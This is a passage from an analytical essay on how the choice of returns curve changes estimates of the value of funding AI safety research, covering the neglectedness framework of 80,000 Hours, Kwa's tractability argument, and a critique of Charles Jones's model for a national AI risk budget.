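The post also includes a linear case, in which growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points and one more person removes 10 in a million. The post's logarithmic result is 49 in a million, about five times as high, but the two cases assume different totals, so the curve alone doesn't explain the difference. If a logarithmic curve removes the same 10 percentage points between 350 and 10,000 people, the next person after the first 350 removes 85 in a million, more than eight times the linear figure.

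The curve also affects estimates of what the field has already achieved. If the gain per doubling is 5 per cent and the remaining risk is 10 percentage points, the existing field of about 1,100 researchers has removed 0.5 points on a linear curve, 1.2 on a square-root curve, and 3.4 on a logarithmic curve that starts at 10 people. Hazem, however, writes that whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on the gain per doubling.

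The same thing happens when comparing the marginal effect at two very different levels of effort, as Cotton-Barratt did for early and later AI. With his median inputs, the direct-value model favoured early scenarios by 3.3 to 1 under logarithmic returns and later ones by 3 to 1 under linear returns. Under square-root returns, the later problem's tenfold larger workforce reduces the value of extra work there by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. The early-to-later ratio becomes 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, so neither scenario has an advantage.

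An estimator should fix whichever quantity they have better grounds to estimate. Someone who knows the field's current projects may be able to judge what twice as many people would do next year, but have little idea what 100,000 people could achieve. Fixing the effect of the next doubling gives that person a fairly stable estimate of the value of one researcher. Someone who has a view only about the eventual total can't estimate the next person's effect without choosing a curve, and should report results from several curves.

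People with views on both can use them to choose the curve. Suppose someone thinks that the next doubling would solve 5 per cent of the problem and that a hundredfold increase would solve 60 per cent. The logarithmic curve gives only 33 per cent for the hundredfold increase, while the square-root curve would already have solved everything. A family of curves that includes both is

share solved = 0.05 × (x^p − 1) / (2^p − 1)

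where p is 1 for linear returns and 1/2 for square-root returns, and the curve becomes logarithmic as p approaches zero. The two beliefs fit a p of about 0.27. The marginal rate is then 0.066, slightly below the logarithmic 0.072, but a tenfold increase solves 21 per cent instead of 17.

### When the difficulty is uncertain

These curves can describe gradual progress. If alignment is a single problem solved all at once, expected returns are logarithmic only for a forecaster who gives every doubling of difficulty the same probability.

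Suppose instead that someone's belief about difficulty is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 100 times the effort so far and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About two thirds of the probability then lies between 10 and 1,000 times that effort.

| Doubling, as multiples of present effort | Chance that it solves the problem, judged today |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2% |
| 10 to 20 | 9% |
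| 50 to 100 | 12% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 9% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 2% |

The next doubling is a sixth as likely to succeed as the doubling from 50 to 100. An estimator who knew only the median could divide the 50 per cent chance of success by the 6.6 doublings needed to reach it, as the log-uniform formula does, and get 7.5 per cent per doubling. That is more than three times the next doubling's chance. Cotton-Barratt's flat approximation is accurate to about a factor of 2 only over the central range of a belief, and today's effort is well outside that range here, at two standard deviations below the median.

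The error matters most to people who expect dangerous AI soon. If the field can reach only ten times its present total effort before such AI arrives, the bell curve gives a 14 per cent chance of success, compared with 25 per cent if each doubling adds a steady 7.5 percentage points.

Although the chance of success rises with each doubling, an extra researcher-year doesn't become more valuable later. The doubling from 50 to 100 takes 50 times as much work as the doubling from 1 to 2 but is only about six times as likely to succeed, so each researcher-year in it is less likely to solve the problem.

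A point estimate, which treats the difficulty as known, produces much larger errors. *ITN 201* lists such estimates among the complications of the three-factor model. In the next table, the median difficulty is always 100 times the effort so far, but the uncertainty around it varies. The last column is for a scenario in which other people will bring total effort to 80 times today's level and a large campaign could raise it to 120 times.

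| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the campaign makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (difficulty is exactly 100 times) | 0% | 100% |
| A factor of 2 | practically 0% | 23% |
| A factor of 3 | 0.02% | 15% |
| A factor of 10 | 2% | 7% |
| A factor of 100 | 5% | 4% |

The campaign looks certain to decide the outcome under a point estimate of the difficulty, but has a 7 per cent chance of doing so if the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten. Other people might solve the problem before reaching 80 times today's effort, or 120 times might still be too little. Anyone who argues that the world will fall just short of solving alignment, and that a little more effort would be enough, is treating a very uncertain difficulty as if it were known. The extra effort could still be worthwhile, since a 7 per cent chance of removing a 10-point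 risk lowers the risk by 0.7 points.

Greater uncertainty has the opposite effect on the next doubling. Someone sure that alignment needs 100 times today's effort should expect nothing from doubling that effort, but someone who could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction should give the doubling a 5 per cent chance of success. So uncertainty about difficulty should lower expectations for work that would bring total effort close to the best guess, and raise them for work that would leave it far below.

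Averages can mislead in a similar way when the size of the risk and the gain per doubling are related. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 2 percentage points and a doubling removes 10 per cent of it, or 0.2 points. If it is hard, the risk is 30 points and a doubling removes 1 per cent of it, or 0.3 points. The expected reduction is therefore 0.25 points. But multiplying the average risk, 16 points, by the average gain, 5.5 per cent, gives 0.88 points, about 3.5 times the correct figure. *ITN 201* advises estimators to look for worldviews that would move several inputs at once. Pessimism about alignment does this by raising the estimated risk and lowering the estimated gain per doubling.

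## Comparing AI risk with other causes

A donor who could support any cause has to compare what another dollar would achieve in AI risk with what it would achieve in a cause like malaria. AI risk tends to do well in such comparisons, partly because it receives so little money. How much this low funding should count in its favor depends on how returns change as funding grows.

### How the curve sets the weight of neglectedness

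Suppose the effect of the next dollar is proportional to r^(−η), where r is the money a problem already receives and η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns have an η of 1, square-root returns 1/2 and linear returns 0. If two problems differ only in their funding, then

advantage of the less funded problem = (funding of the other problem / its own funding)^η

80,000 Hours compares global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with efforts to tackle factory farming, which receive less than $100 million, a 3,000-fold difference. Its newer guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the factory farming figure at about $400 million, which reduces the difference to 750-fold.

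| Returns | η | Advantage of factory farming, at 3,000 times less funding | At 750 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling solves 10% of what remains | 1.15 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 3,000 | 750 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 55 | 27 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 curve for GiveWell | 0.375 | 20 | 12 |
| Linear | 0 | none | none |

The three-factor formula is correct on every row if it uses a separate estimate of the gain per doubling for each problem. On the square-root curve, a doubling solves 55 times as much of the better-funded problem, which reduces a 3,000-fold advantage in neglectedness to 55-fold. But anyone who uses a standard 10 per cent for both problems is assuming logarithmic returns. One critic noticed that 80,000 Hours' published solvability scores were nearly the same for every problem, so differences in neglectedness counted almost in full.

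People can estimate η where records exist, but nobody has comparable cost figures for AI risk work. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300, while the cheapest programmes today cost about $3,000 per life. η is 1 if spending rose tenfold in between, and 1/2 if it rose a hundredfold.

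Comparisons between causes also depend on whether effort is measured per year or as a running total. If two research problems each receive $1 billion a year, one for the past 5 years and the other for the past 50, the older one has received ten times as much in total. If returns are logarithmic in total funding, its next dollar therefore achieves a tenth as much.

### AI risk against climate change and global health

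80,000 Hours gives an upper estimate of about $1 billion a year in funding for AI alignment and control, compared with about $100 billion for climate change. Both are order-of-magnitude figures for government and grant funding. How much of an advantage AI risk work has from being less funded depends on what else counts as funding.

| Funding counted | Climate change | AI risk | AI's advantage, logarithmic | Square root |
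|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and grants | $100 billion | $1 billion | 100 | 10 |
| Philanthropy only | $6–10 billion | $120 million | 50–83 | 7–9 |
| All climate finance, but only grants and government money for AI | $1.6 trillion | $1 billion | 1,600 | 40 |

The last row is an uneven comparison because it includes commercial investment for climate change but not for AI. Suppose a donor thinks that, if the two causes had equal funding, the next dollar for climate change would do 20 times as much good as the next dollar for AI. Using the first row's figures, that donor should choose AI if returns are logarithmic, but climate change if returns grow with the square root of funding.

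80,000 Hours thinks work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as the best work in global health. Its estimate starts with AI risk receiving under 1 per cent as much money as global health. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally large, this makes the next dollar about 100 times as effective. 80,000 Hours then adjusts the estimate up because AI threatens everyone alive and all future generations, and down because AI risk is less tractable and very large differences are usually exaggerated, which brings it back to 100. If returns followed a square-root curve, the starting estimate would be 10 times.

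As a check, the guide supposes that 10,000 people could together lower the risk by 1 per cent, the equivalent of saving 80 million lives. That is 8,000 lives each, perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save by donating to global health throughout a career. The 80 million is correct only if "1 per cent" means one percentage point. If it means 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, each person saves 800 lives, about twice as many as the donor. (Future generations would raise either figure.)

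### Kwa's hundredfold range

Kwa's 2022 post is about how much problems differ in tractability. It opens with an imagined conversation in which one person thinks cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. The other agrees, but says A might be 100 times less tractable, which would reduce its advantage to a factor of three. Kwa thinks the claim about tractability is much stronger than it sounds.

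The 80,000 Hours rubric lets scale vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and solvability by four. Kwa expects solvability to vary by only two or three orders of magnitude among problems that people seriously consider. If doubling the resources for a baseline problem solves 10 per cent of it, a doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, but such problems are rarely also large and neglected. For a problem ten times less tractable than the baseline, a thousandfold increase in resources would solve only 10 per cent. Kwa thinks that such an increase would give humanity a much better chance than that even of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A doubling should therefore solve between 1 and 100 per cent of most problems.

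One reader asked whether Kwa was assuming the conclusion. Kwa replied that the assumption was that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness, and that the conclusion about different problems follows from it. But logarithmic returns alone don't produce the hundredfold range, because returns are also logarithmic if every doubling of effort solves 0.001 per cent of a problem. The upper limit exists because nobody can solve more than 100 per cent of a problem, and the lower limit comes from Kwa's judgement about a thousandfold increase in effort. Someone who thinks that 1,000 times today's effort would have only a 1 per cent chance of solving alignment can accept logarithmic returns and still put the tractability of AI risk at 0.1 per cent per doubling, below the range.

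Another reader imagined two equally important problems, one with a thousandth of the other's funding, where an extra dollar does the same good on either. By the formula, the less funded problem must be a thousand times less tractable. (The reader mistakenly wrote that its tractability would be "higher".) Kwa answered that returns are roughly logarithmic when the effort required could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, and that most problems then have similar tractability.

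The same reader also imagined a researcher who will solve alignment after 20 years. The reader argued that today's work contributes equally to "solve alignment" and to "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow", but the first is worth far more, so their tractabilities must differ enormously. Kwa replied that knowing the solution will take 20 years is the kind of information that makes the logarithmic assumption fail.

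Tractability estimates may fall in a narrow range partly because of how people define problems. A third reader suggested that people choose definitions that leave a problem mostly unsolved but not hopelessly vast. For example, fewer than 10 per cent of people are undernourished, yet it seems unnatural to call global undernourishment 90 per cent solved. The choice of definition doesn't change how much good a dollar does, since defining a problem more narrowly reduces its scale and raises its tractability in proportion, but it does make tractability figures look more alike.

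A fourth reader tried to refute Kwa with maths problems, which could take from 10 hours for a long hand calculation to 100,000 hours for research far ahead of its time. Without the extremes, the range was about a hundredfold, and the reader ended up agreeing with Kwa. But hours are a poor measure of tractability per doubling, because in Cotton-Barratt's formula, making a problem 100,000 times harder reduced the gain per doubling only to a sixth of what it was. Another commenter estimated that researchers had already spent 100,000 hours on alignment without agreeing on a solution, and inferred that alignment is especially hard.

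Published estimates of the share of AI risk that doubling resources would solve run from 1 to 10 per cent, in the lower half of Kwa's range. If doubling resources would solve 1 per cent of AI risk but 10 per cent of climate change, AI's hundredfold advantage from neglectedness shrinks to a tenfold advantage overall. That advantage would disappear if, with the other figure unchanged, doubling resources solved all of climate change or only 0.1 per cent of AI risk.

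### Whether neglectedness counts for too much

Some critics think that 80,000 Hours relies too heavily on neglectedness. One complained that its climate change profile listed $8 billion a year of US government spending as an argument against working on the problem. The critic wrote that an entrepreneur would hardly see a lot of new money going into a field as a reason to stay out of it.

This critic wants people to find out how quickly returns diminish in each cause instead of building diminishing returns into the definitions. Returns may diminish slowly in a very large problem, such as creating a robust system of global governance, because it contains many tasks at every level of difficulty.

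Organisations may also leave the best opportunities untouched. On a list of 76 British animal charities, the critic found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming. If the charities are of similar size, someone joining the work on factory farming should count the effort of 4 charities rather than 76. On a logarithmic curve, they would achieve 19 times as much as the larger count implies. This is a good reason to measure neglectedness more narrowly, but it doesn't show that neglectedness is unimportant.

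The critic also argues that diminishing returns hardly matter for problems like alignment, where most of the value may come only when the work is complete. If researchers knew how much work remained, every year of it would be equally necessary. But because their uncertainty about the amount spans several orders of magnitude, expected returns are again logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's single-problem model.

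The critic's point about people is stronger. A few individuals make most of the progress in many fields, so a person's suitability for a cause may matter more than how crowded it is. The 80,000 Hours framework allows for this by giving personal fit up to four points. Four points represent a factor of 100, which is enough to cancel AI's whole funding advantage over climate change.

Neglectedness is also less informative when other donors choose well. Suppose they all share the same values, know the facts and always fund the best remaining opportunity. They will move money between causes until the next dollar does equal good in each. If one cause then gets a hundredth as much money as another, there is a good reason for it, and an additional donor gains nothing by preferring the smaller cause. There can also be practical obstacles. One of Kwa's readers gave the example of a brilliant plan to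 reduce air pollution in China that funding rules prevent foreign donors from paying for.

Neglect is a better sign that extra funding would do a lot of good when others neglect a cause because they don't value it. If informed donors care about a cause only a tenth as much as someone else does, they will stop funding it when the next dollar still does ten times as much good, by that person's standards, as it would elsewhere. The factor of ten is the same whatever the value of η, as long as returns diminish. 80,000 Hours uses this argument for problems that affect future generations, whose interests it thinks society greatly undervalues. For donors who agree, this argument is a firmer reason to favour AI risk than the ratio of budgets, unless others are staying away because they know the work won't succeed.

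### Estimating the effect of a dollar directly

Critics also object that the percentage increase in resources cancels out of the formula, so an unrelated quantity would work just as well in its place. They would rather estimate the good done per dollar directly.

In one example, the economist Lant Pritchett estimates the return on funding economists without needing to know how neglected economics is. He supposes that 40,000 economists cost $150,000 a year each for 50 years, or $300 billion, and achieved nothing except to make China's change of economic policy 4 percentage points more likely. That change produced about $14 trillion of extra output, so the economists would have returned about $1.87 per dollar, compared with $1.72 for a well-tested anti-poverty programme.

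But $1.87 is the average return on all economists, and a donor needs to know the return on the next one. On a logarithmic curve, the average can be several times the return on the next one, as in the earlier example of dividing the AI safety field's past achievements by its headcount. The neglectedness term helps prevent this mistake because people who use it have to start from the current level of effort.

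Defenders, like Cotton-Barratt, argue for splitting the question because the parts are easier to answer. Few people can guess what another $1,000 would do for AI safety, but they may have some idea of how much good a solution would do, what doubling the field would achieve, and how much the field spends now. They can also check each answer separately. One critic thought splitting the question made it no easier, because either way someone has to work out how much money would solve the whole problem. However, getting from that total to the effect of the next $1,000 requires a curve, and in the earlier test with a fixed total, the choice of curve changed the result by a factor of up to 25, compared with about 1.5 when the estimate started from the next doubling.

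80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where there are good data on past programmes. It designed the framework for political advocacy, original research and fields without well-studied methods, and AI safety includes all three. A donor can therefore use recorded costs per life saved for malaria and the framework's three factors for AI risk, but the AI risk estimate will be far less certain.

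### The four-point rule

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems' total scores differ by at least four points. A four-point difference means that work on one problem is a hundred times as effective as work on the other.

A hypothetical example shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose each of the three scores for each problem is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent. The gap between two problems' totals then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. A problem with a four-point lead is better about 96 per cent of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 80 per cent. If the typical error is a factor of ten, which is as large as the full range of published gains per doubling for AI safety, a problem with a four-point lead is better only about 79 per cent of the time.

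80,000 Hours doesn't believe the largest differences between its scores, which imply that working on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as working on others. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on an unpromising problem can turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. Its newer guide adds that the largest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat less solvable. To avoid exaggerating neglectedness, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem already receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

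Whether the gap between two problems' scores passes the four-point test can depend on the returns curve. If both problems have the same default solvability score, the gap in their neglectedness scores is corrected by multiplying it by η. AI risk receives a hundredth of the funding that climate change does, which gives it a four-point lead on a logarithmic curve but only two points on a square-root curve. Funding would have to differ 10,000-fold for neglectedness alone to produce a four-point lead on the square-root curve.

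According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, a lead of about six points. On the current rubric, spending of $10 million a year on AI risk scores 8 for neglectedness and $300 billion on global health scores 0, so neglectedness accounts for more than the whole lead. With square-root returns and default solvability scores, the lead would shrink to about two points, and with linear returns health would be about two points ahead. No correction is needed if 80,000 Hours separately judged the effect of doubling each effort.

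### What more funding does to the score

AI risk has become less neglected since then. A field of 1,100 people, or $120 million a year, scores about 6 for neglectedness, and the newer guide's upper estimate of $1 billion scores 4. If nothing else had changed, the six-point lead over health would now be two to four points. Raising the estimated risk from 3 to 10 per cent would add back about one point.

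AI safety may receive much more money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, according to The Next Web, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets between them. Paying out 10 per cent a year would release $37 billion a year. Most of it may go to other causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much could reach AI safety in the strict sense and how much the field could use well. The table adds different shares of the $37 billion to the 2024 total of $120 million.

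| Share going to AI safety | Yearly funding | Neglectedness score | Value of the next dollar compared with today, logarithmic | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | 5.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | $490 million | 4.6 | 24% | 49% |
| 3% | $1.2 billion | 3.8 | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | $3.8 billion | 2.8 | 3% | 18% |

If a tenth of the money went to AI safety, the score would fall by three points, almost enough to erase a lead in which 80,000 Hours would be reasonably confident. The score could fall even before the money arrives, because 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. For research that accumulates, money spent in 2030 reduces the value of adding money today. Work that people need before the new money arrives keeps the higher score.

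Newer problems within AI are still much less crowded. 80,000 Hours counts tens of people working directly on the risk that someone uses AI to concentrate power, compared with about 1,000 on alignment and control. If the smaller group has 50 people, one more person there would accomplish 20 times as much as one more in the larger group under logarithmic returns, or 4.5 times as much under square-root returns, other things being equal. Yet 80,000 Hours ranks the two problems as nearly tied. Under logarithmic returns, that ranking makes sense only if the risk of losing control of AI is larger or more solvable, by a combined factor of about 20.

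## Setting a national budget for reducing AI risk

A donor who adds $1 million to AI safety needs to know only the current slope of the returns curve, so curves that agree on the next doubling give similar answers. A government may be considering far larger sums. One per cent of US GDP is about $310 billion a year, roughly 2,600 times the $120 million that philanthropists gave in 2024. Reaching that level would take more than eleven doublings, and the figures discussed so far were mostly chosen for the first doubling.

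### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to set such a budget is Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). It starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to COVID, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

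The model treats the country as one person with income y over a period of T years. That person spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), and if it doesn't, the danger is over. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

where u(c) is the benefit of consumption, V is the value of the life that remains after the period, and β discounts it for coming later. At the best budget, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, so u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

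s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and the elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of annual consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years' consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so Jones suggests a budget of at least 1.8 per cent of GDP.

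The elasticity depends on the returns curve, for which Jones uses a saturating exponential:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
| φ | Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 1/2 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 1/2 |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 |
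| N | Population, each person spending x | 1 (a choice of units) |
| α | Effectiveness of spending, set so that αN = −T ln(1 − ξ) | 6.9 |
| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 per year |

In the baseline, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 per cent, and no amount lowers it below 0.5 per cent. For the full calculation, Jones reduces the value of life from 180 years' consumption to about 120, to account for discounting and for people being ten years older when the risk arrives. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

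| Assumption changed | Best budget, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the budget, as the second-to-last row shows, because it leaves less risk to remove.

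Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The average budget was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and 65 per cent of the simulations recommended at least 1 per cent. A third recommended spending nothing. That happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety, which is approximately when

ξ × T × (value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

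In the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. The product is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or if only a tenth of the risk were removable, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

Later versions keep these results. The abstract of the book chapter that Jones went on to publish still says that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, again reports an average slightly above 8 per cent and a budget of zero in about a third of the simulations. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in a Chinese translation of a later article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026). The model is older than that.)

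### An error in the units

The baseline budget, 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, costs more than the risk reduction is worth at Jones's own value of $10 million per life. It costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, given that a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The same is true of an example in Jones's slides from August 2025, in which spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. That reduction is worth only $25,000 per person.

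The model produces this recommendation because it expresses income in ten-year units but the value of life in single years. A unit of income is ten years' GDP, so a life worth 120 years' consumption should enter the equation as 12. Entering it as 120 overstates the value of safety tenfold. When the units match, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget in the baseline is zero.

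According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best security budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. The result also holds for a saturating exponential. The expected loss from the removable risk is 0.6 years of GDP, so the limit is 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's 15.8 per cent is about seven times this limit.

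The correction matters less to someone who thinks the risk is higher. Multiplying the risk by ten exactly offsets dividing the value of life by ten, so the results in the table above are right for risks ten times as large.

| Risk without spending | Best budget as published | Best budget with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | (not given) | 8.3% |
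| 10% | (not given) | 15.8% |

On this curve, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.4 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so anyone who accepts those figures can still defend a very large budget. But the claim that a 1 per cent risk is enough doesn't hold unless future generations count. Counting one future generation, as in the last row of the earlier table, raises the corrected budget from zero to about 2.7 per cent. By a rough recalculation, the best budget would be zero in more than four fifths of the original simulations, compared with the published figure of one third.

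### The budget under logarithmic returns

Suppose instead that each doubling of yearly spending removes 5 per cent of the original risk. If spending is x and its present level is x₀, then

δ(x) = δ₀ (1 − 0.05 log₂(x/x₀))

and elasticity times risk, which is −xδ′(x), equals 0.05 δ₀/ln 2. For a 1 per cent risk this is about 0.00072 at every level of spending, because the elasticity rises as the risk falls. With a value of life of 180, as in Jones's simple condition,

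s / (1 − s) = 0.00072 × 180 ≈ 0.13

and the best budget is about 11.5 per cent of GDP. This figure has the same units problem, since it sets one year's spending against a risk reduction that takes ten years of it. Using 18 in place of 180 gives 1.3 per cent, or about $400 billion a year.

The next table uses matching units and otherwise follows Jones's full calculation, including the lower value of life, which reduces the 1.3 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The last four curves start from $120 million a year, and on each, doubling that amount removes 5 per cent of the risk.

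| Curve | Best yearly budget, 1% risk | Doublings from today | Best yearly budget, 10% risk | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's saturating exponential | nothing | – | 15.8% of GDP ($4.9 trillion) | 15 |
| Logarithmic | 0.9% ($270 billion) | 11 | 7.5% ($2.3 trillion) | 14 |
| Fixed share of what remains | 0.5% ($160 billion) | 10 | 4.2% ($1.3 trillion) | 13 |
| Square root | 0.03% ($10 billion) | 6 | 0.03% ($10 billion) | 6 |
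| Linear | 0.01% ($2.5 billion) | 4 | 0.01% ($2.5 billion) | 4 |

For a 1 per cent risk, the logarithmic budget is more than 100 times the linear one, although both curves give the same benefit for the next doubling of spending. The linear and square-root curves give the smallest budgets because they reach a point where all the risk is removed. On the linear curve, this happens at 21 times today's spending. A large budget therefore follows from thinking that research keeps helping but never removes all the risk, rather than from optimism about safety research.

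Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, interprets Jones's results as showing that funding is over a thousand times too low ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). In the table, this is true for the logarithmic curve and the curve that removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but not for the linear or square-root curves. For Jones's own curve, it depends on whether the risk is closer to 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

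Jones's curve differs from the others at today's spending too. Doubling $120 million a year for ten years would add $1.2 billion, about 0.004 per cent of one year's GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, that removes about 0.001 per cent of the risk, several thousand times less than the 5 per cent that Hazem's calculator uses. Jones set the curve by asking what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. Its exponential form spreads the reduction in risk almost evenly over the first trillions of dollars, while a logarithmic curve puts most of it near the beginning.

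Jones calls spending $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. Over ten years, this would cost about $2,900 per American. On the logarithmic curve, it amounts to 9.7 doublings, which would remove almost half of a 1 per cent risk. That reduction is worth about $48,000 per person, 16 times the cost. On Jones's curve, the same spending would remove about 0.01 percentage points of risk, worth $1,100 per person, or 38 cents per dollar spent.

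### Trusting one figure over eleven doublings

Hazem's 5 per cent was originally an illustration of how much the next doubling of spending might reduce the risk. A national budget depends on the last doubling, because a government should stop when further spending no longer pays for itself. Suppose the next few doublings do remove 5 per cent each, but the gain falls to 1 per cent by the time spending reaches tens of billions of dollars. The best budget for a 1 per cent risk is then about $55 billion a year. Someone who was right about the next doubling, but assumed that later ones would also remove 5 per cent, would recommend $270 billion, about five times as much.

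At the 80,000 Hours rate of $100 million per 1,000 staff, $270 billion would pay for 2.7 million people, while the field has about 1,100. Nobody has experience of safety research on that scale, and much of the money would probably go to computing power or to slowing AI down, so later doublings of spending would pay for different things than the first ones. The assumption also concerns yearly spending sustained for a decade, and a country couldn't reach that level of spending immediately.

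Economists don't agree on the returns curve either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the partly square-root returns of Gan's model rather than Jones's exponential.

The logarithmic curve also means that the model always recommends some spending if the gain per doubling is above zero, because the effect of another dollar grows without limit as spending approaches zero. For a 1 per cent risk, the best budget exceeds today's $120 million whenever a doubling removes more than about 0.002 per cent of the risk, which is roughly 1/450 of the lowest published figure. But a logarithmic curve can describe only the middle range of effort, which excludes spending near zero. Jones's curve has a finite slope at zero, so it can recommend spending nothing if the risk is small or research is ineffective.

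### Cheaper ways to save lives

How AI risk work compares with health programmes depends on the size of the budget. A budget based on $10 million per life seems hard to defend when some health programmes save a life for about $3,000. But suppose the risk is 1 per cent and threatens 8 billion people. On the logarithmic curve, the next doubling costs $1.2 billion over ten years and saves 4 million lives in expectation, or about $300 per life, a tenth of what the health programmes cost.

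The cost per life rises in proportion to spending, reaching $3,000 when AI safety receives about $1.7 billion a year. Someone who wanted to save the most lives per dollar would stop there and fund health programmes until their cost rose too. On Jones's curve, the cost per life is about $1.1 million even for the first dollar spent on AI safety, so health programmes save more lives per dollar from the start.

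The usual reply is that governments don't choose between these two uses. They pay millions of dollars per life saved for safer roads and cleaner air at home while leaving cheaper ways to save lives abroad unfunded, so AI safety should have to meet the same domestic standard. Another reply is that the cheapest health programmes couldn't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars at $3,000 per life saved. Both replies support the $270 billion as domestic policy, but they don't show that it is the best use of the money for the world.

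Counting future generations could change the comparison with malaria prevention, which doesn't reduce extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should set this consideration aside. Taking it seriously would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which they think a democratic government cannot impose. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. For AI, the corrected model also supports this if the risk is 5 per cent, but at 1 per cent the result depends on the returns curve.

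### Whose lives, and at what price

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly but questions the $10 million value per life. That figure comes from people's decisions about cars or aircraft, where safety mostly benefits those who pay for it. The loss from extinction may not exactly equal the sum of the losses from individual deaths, and a country that prevents extinction also saves people everywhere else.

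Chevalier's test case is defence against asteroids. The United States has spent about $3 billion on it, by a generous count, and has lowered the chance of a collision that would wipe out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For a population of 340 million, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses after allowing for age. With the lower value and the logarithmic curve, the best AI budget for a 1 per cent risk falls from $270 billion to about $27 billion, which is still more than 200 times today's spending.

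The asteroid figure itself assumes constant returns. If returns diminish, the last dollar saved fewer lives than the average one, so spending it implies a value of life above $0.75 million. Chevalier acknowledges this but thinks the spending is probably still low. The low spending may also show that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or that politicians ignore voters, so it is weak evidence of what a government ought to spend. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of American adults thought that NASA shouldn't do the work.

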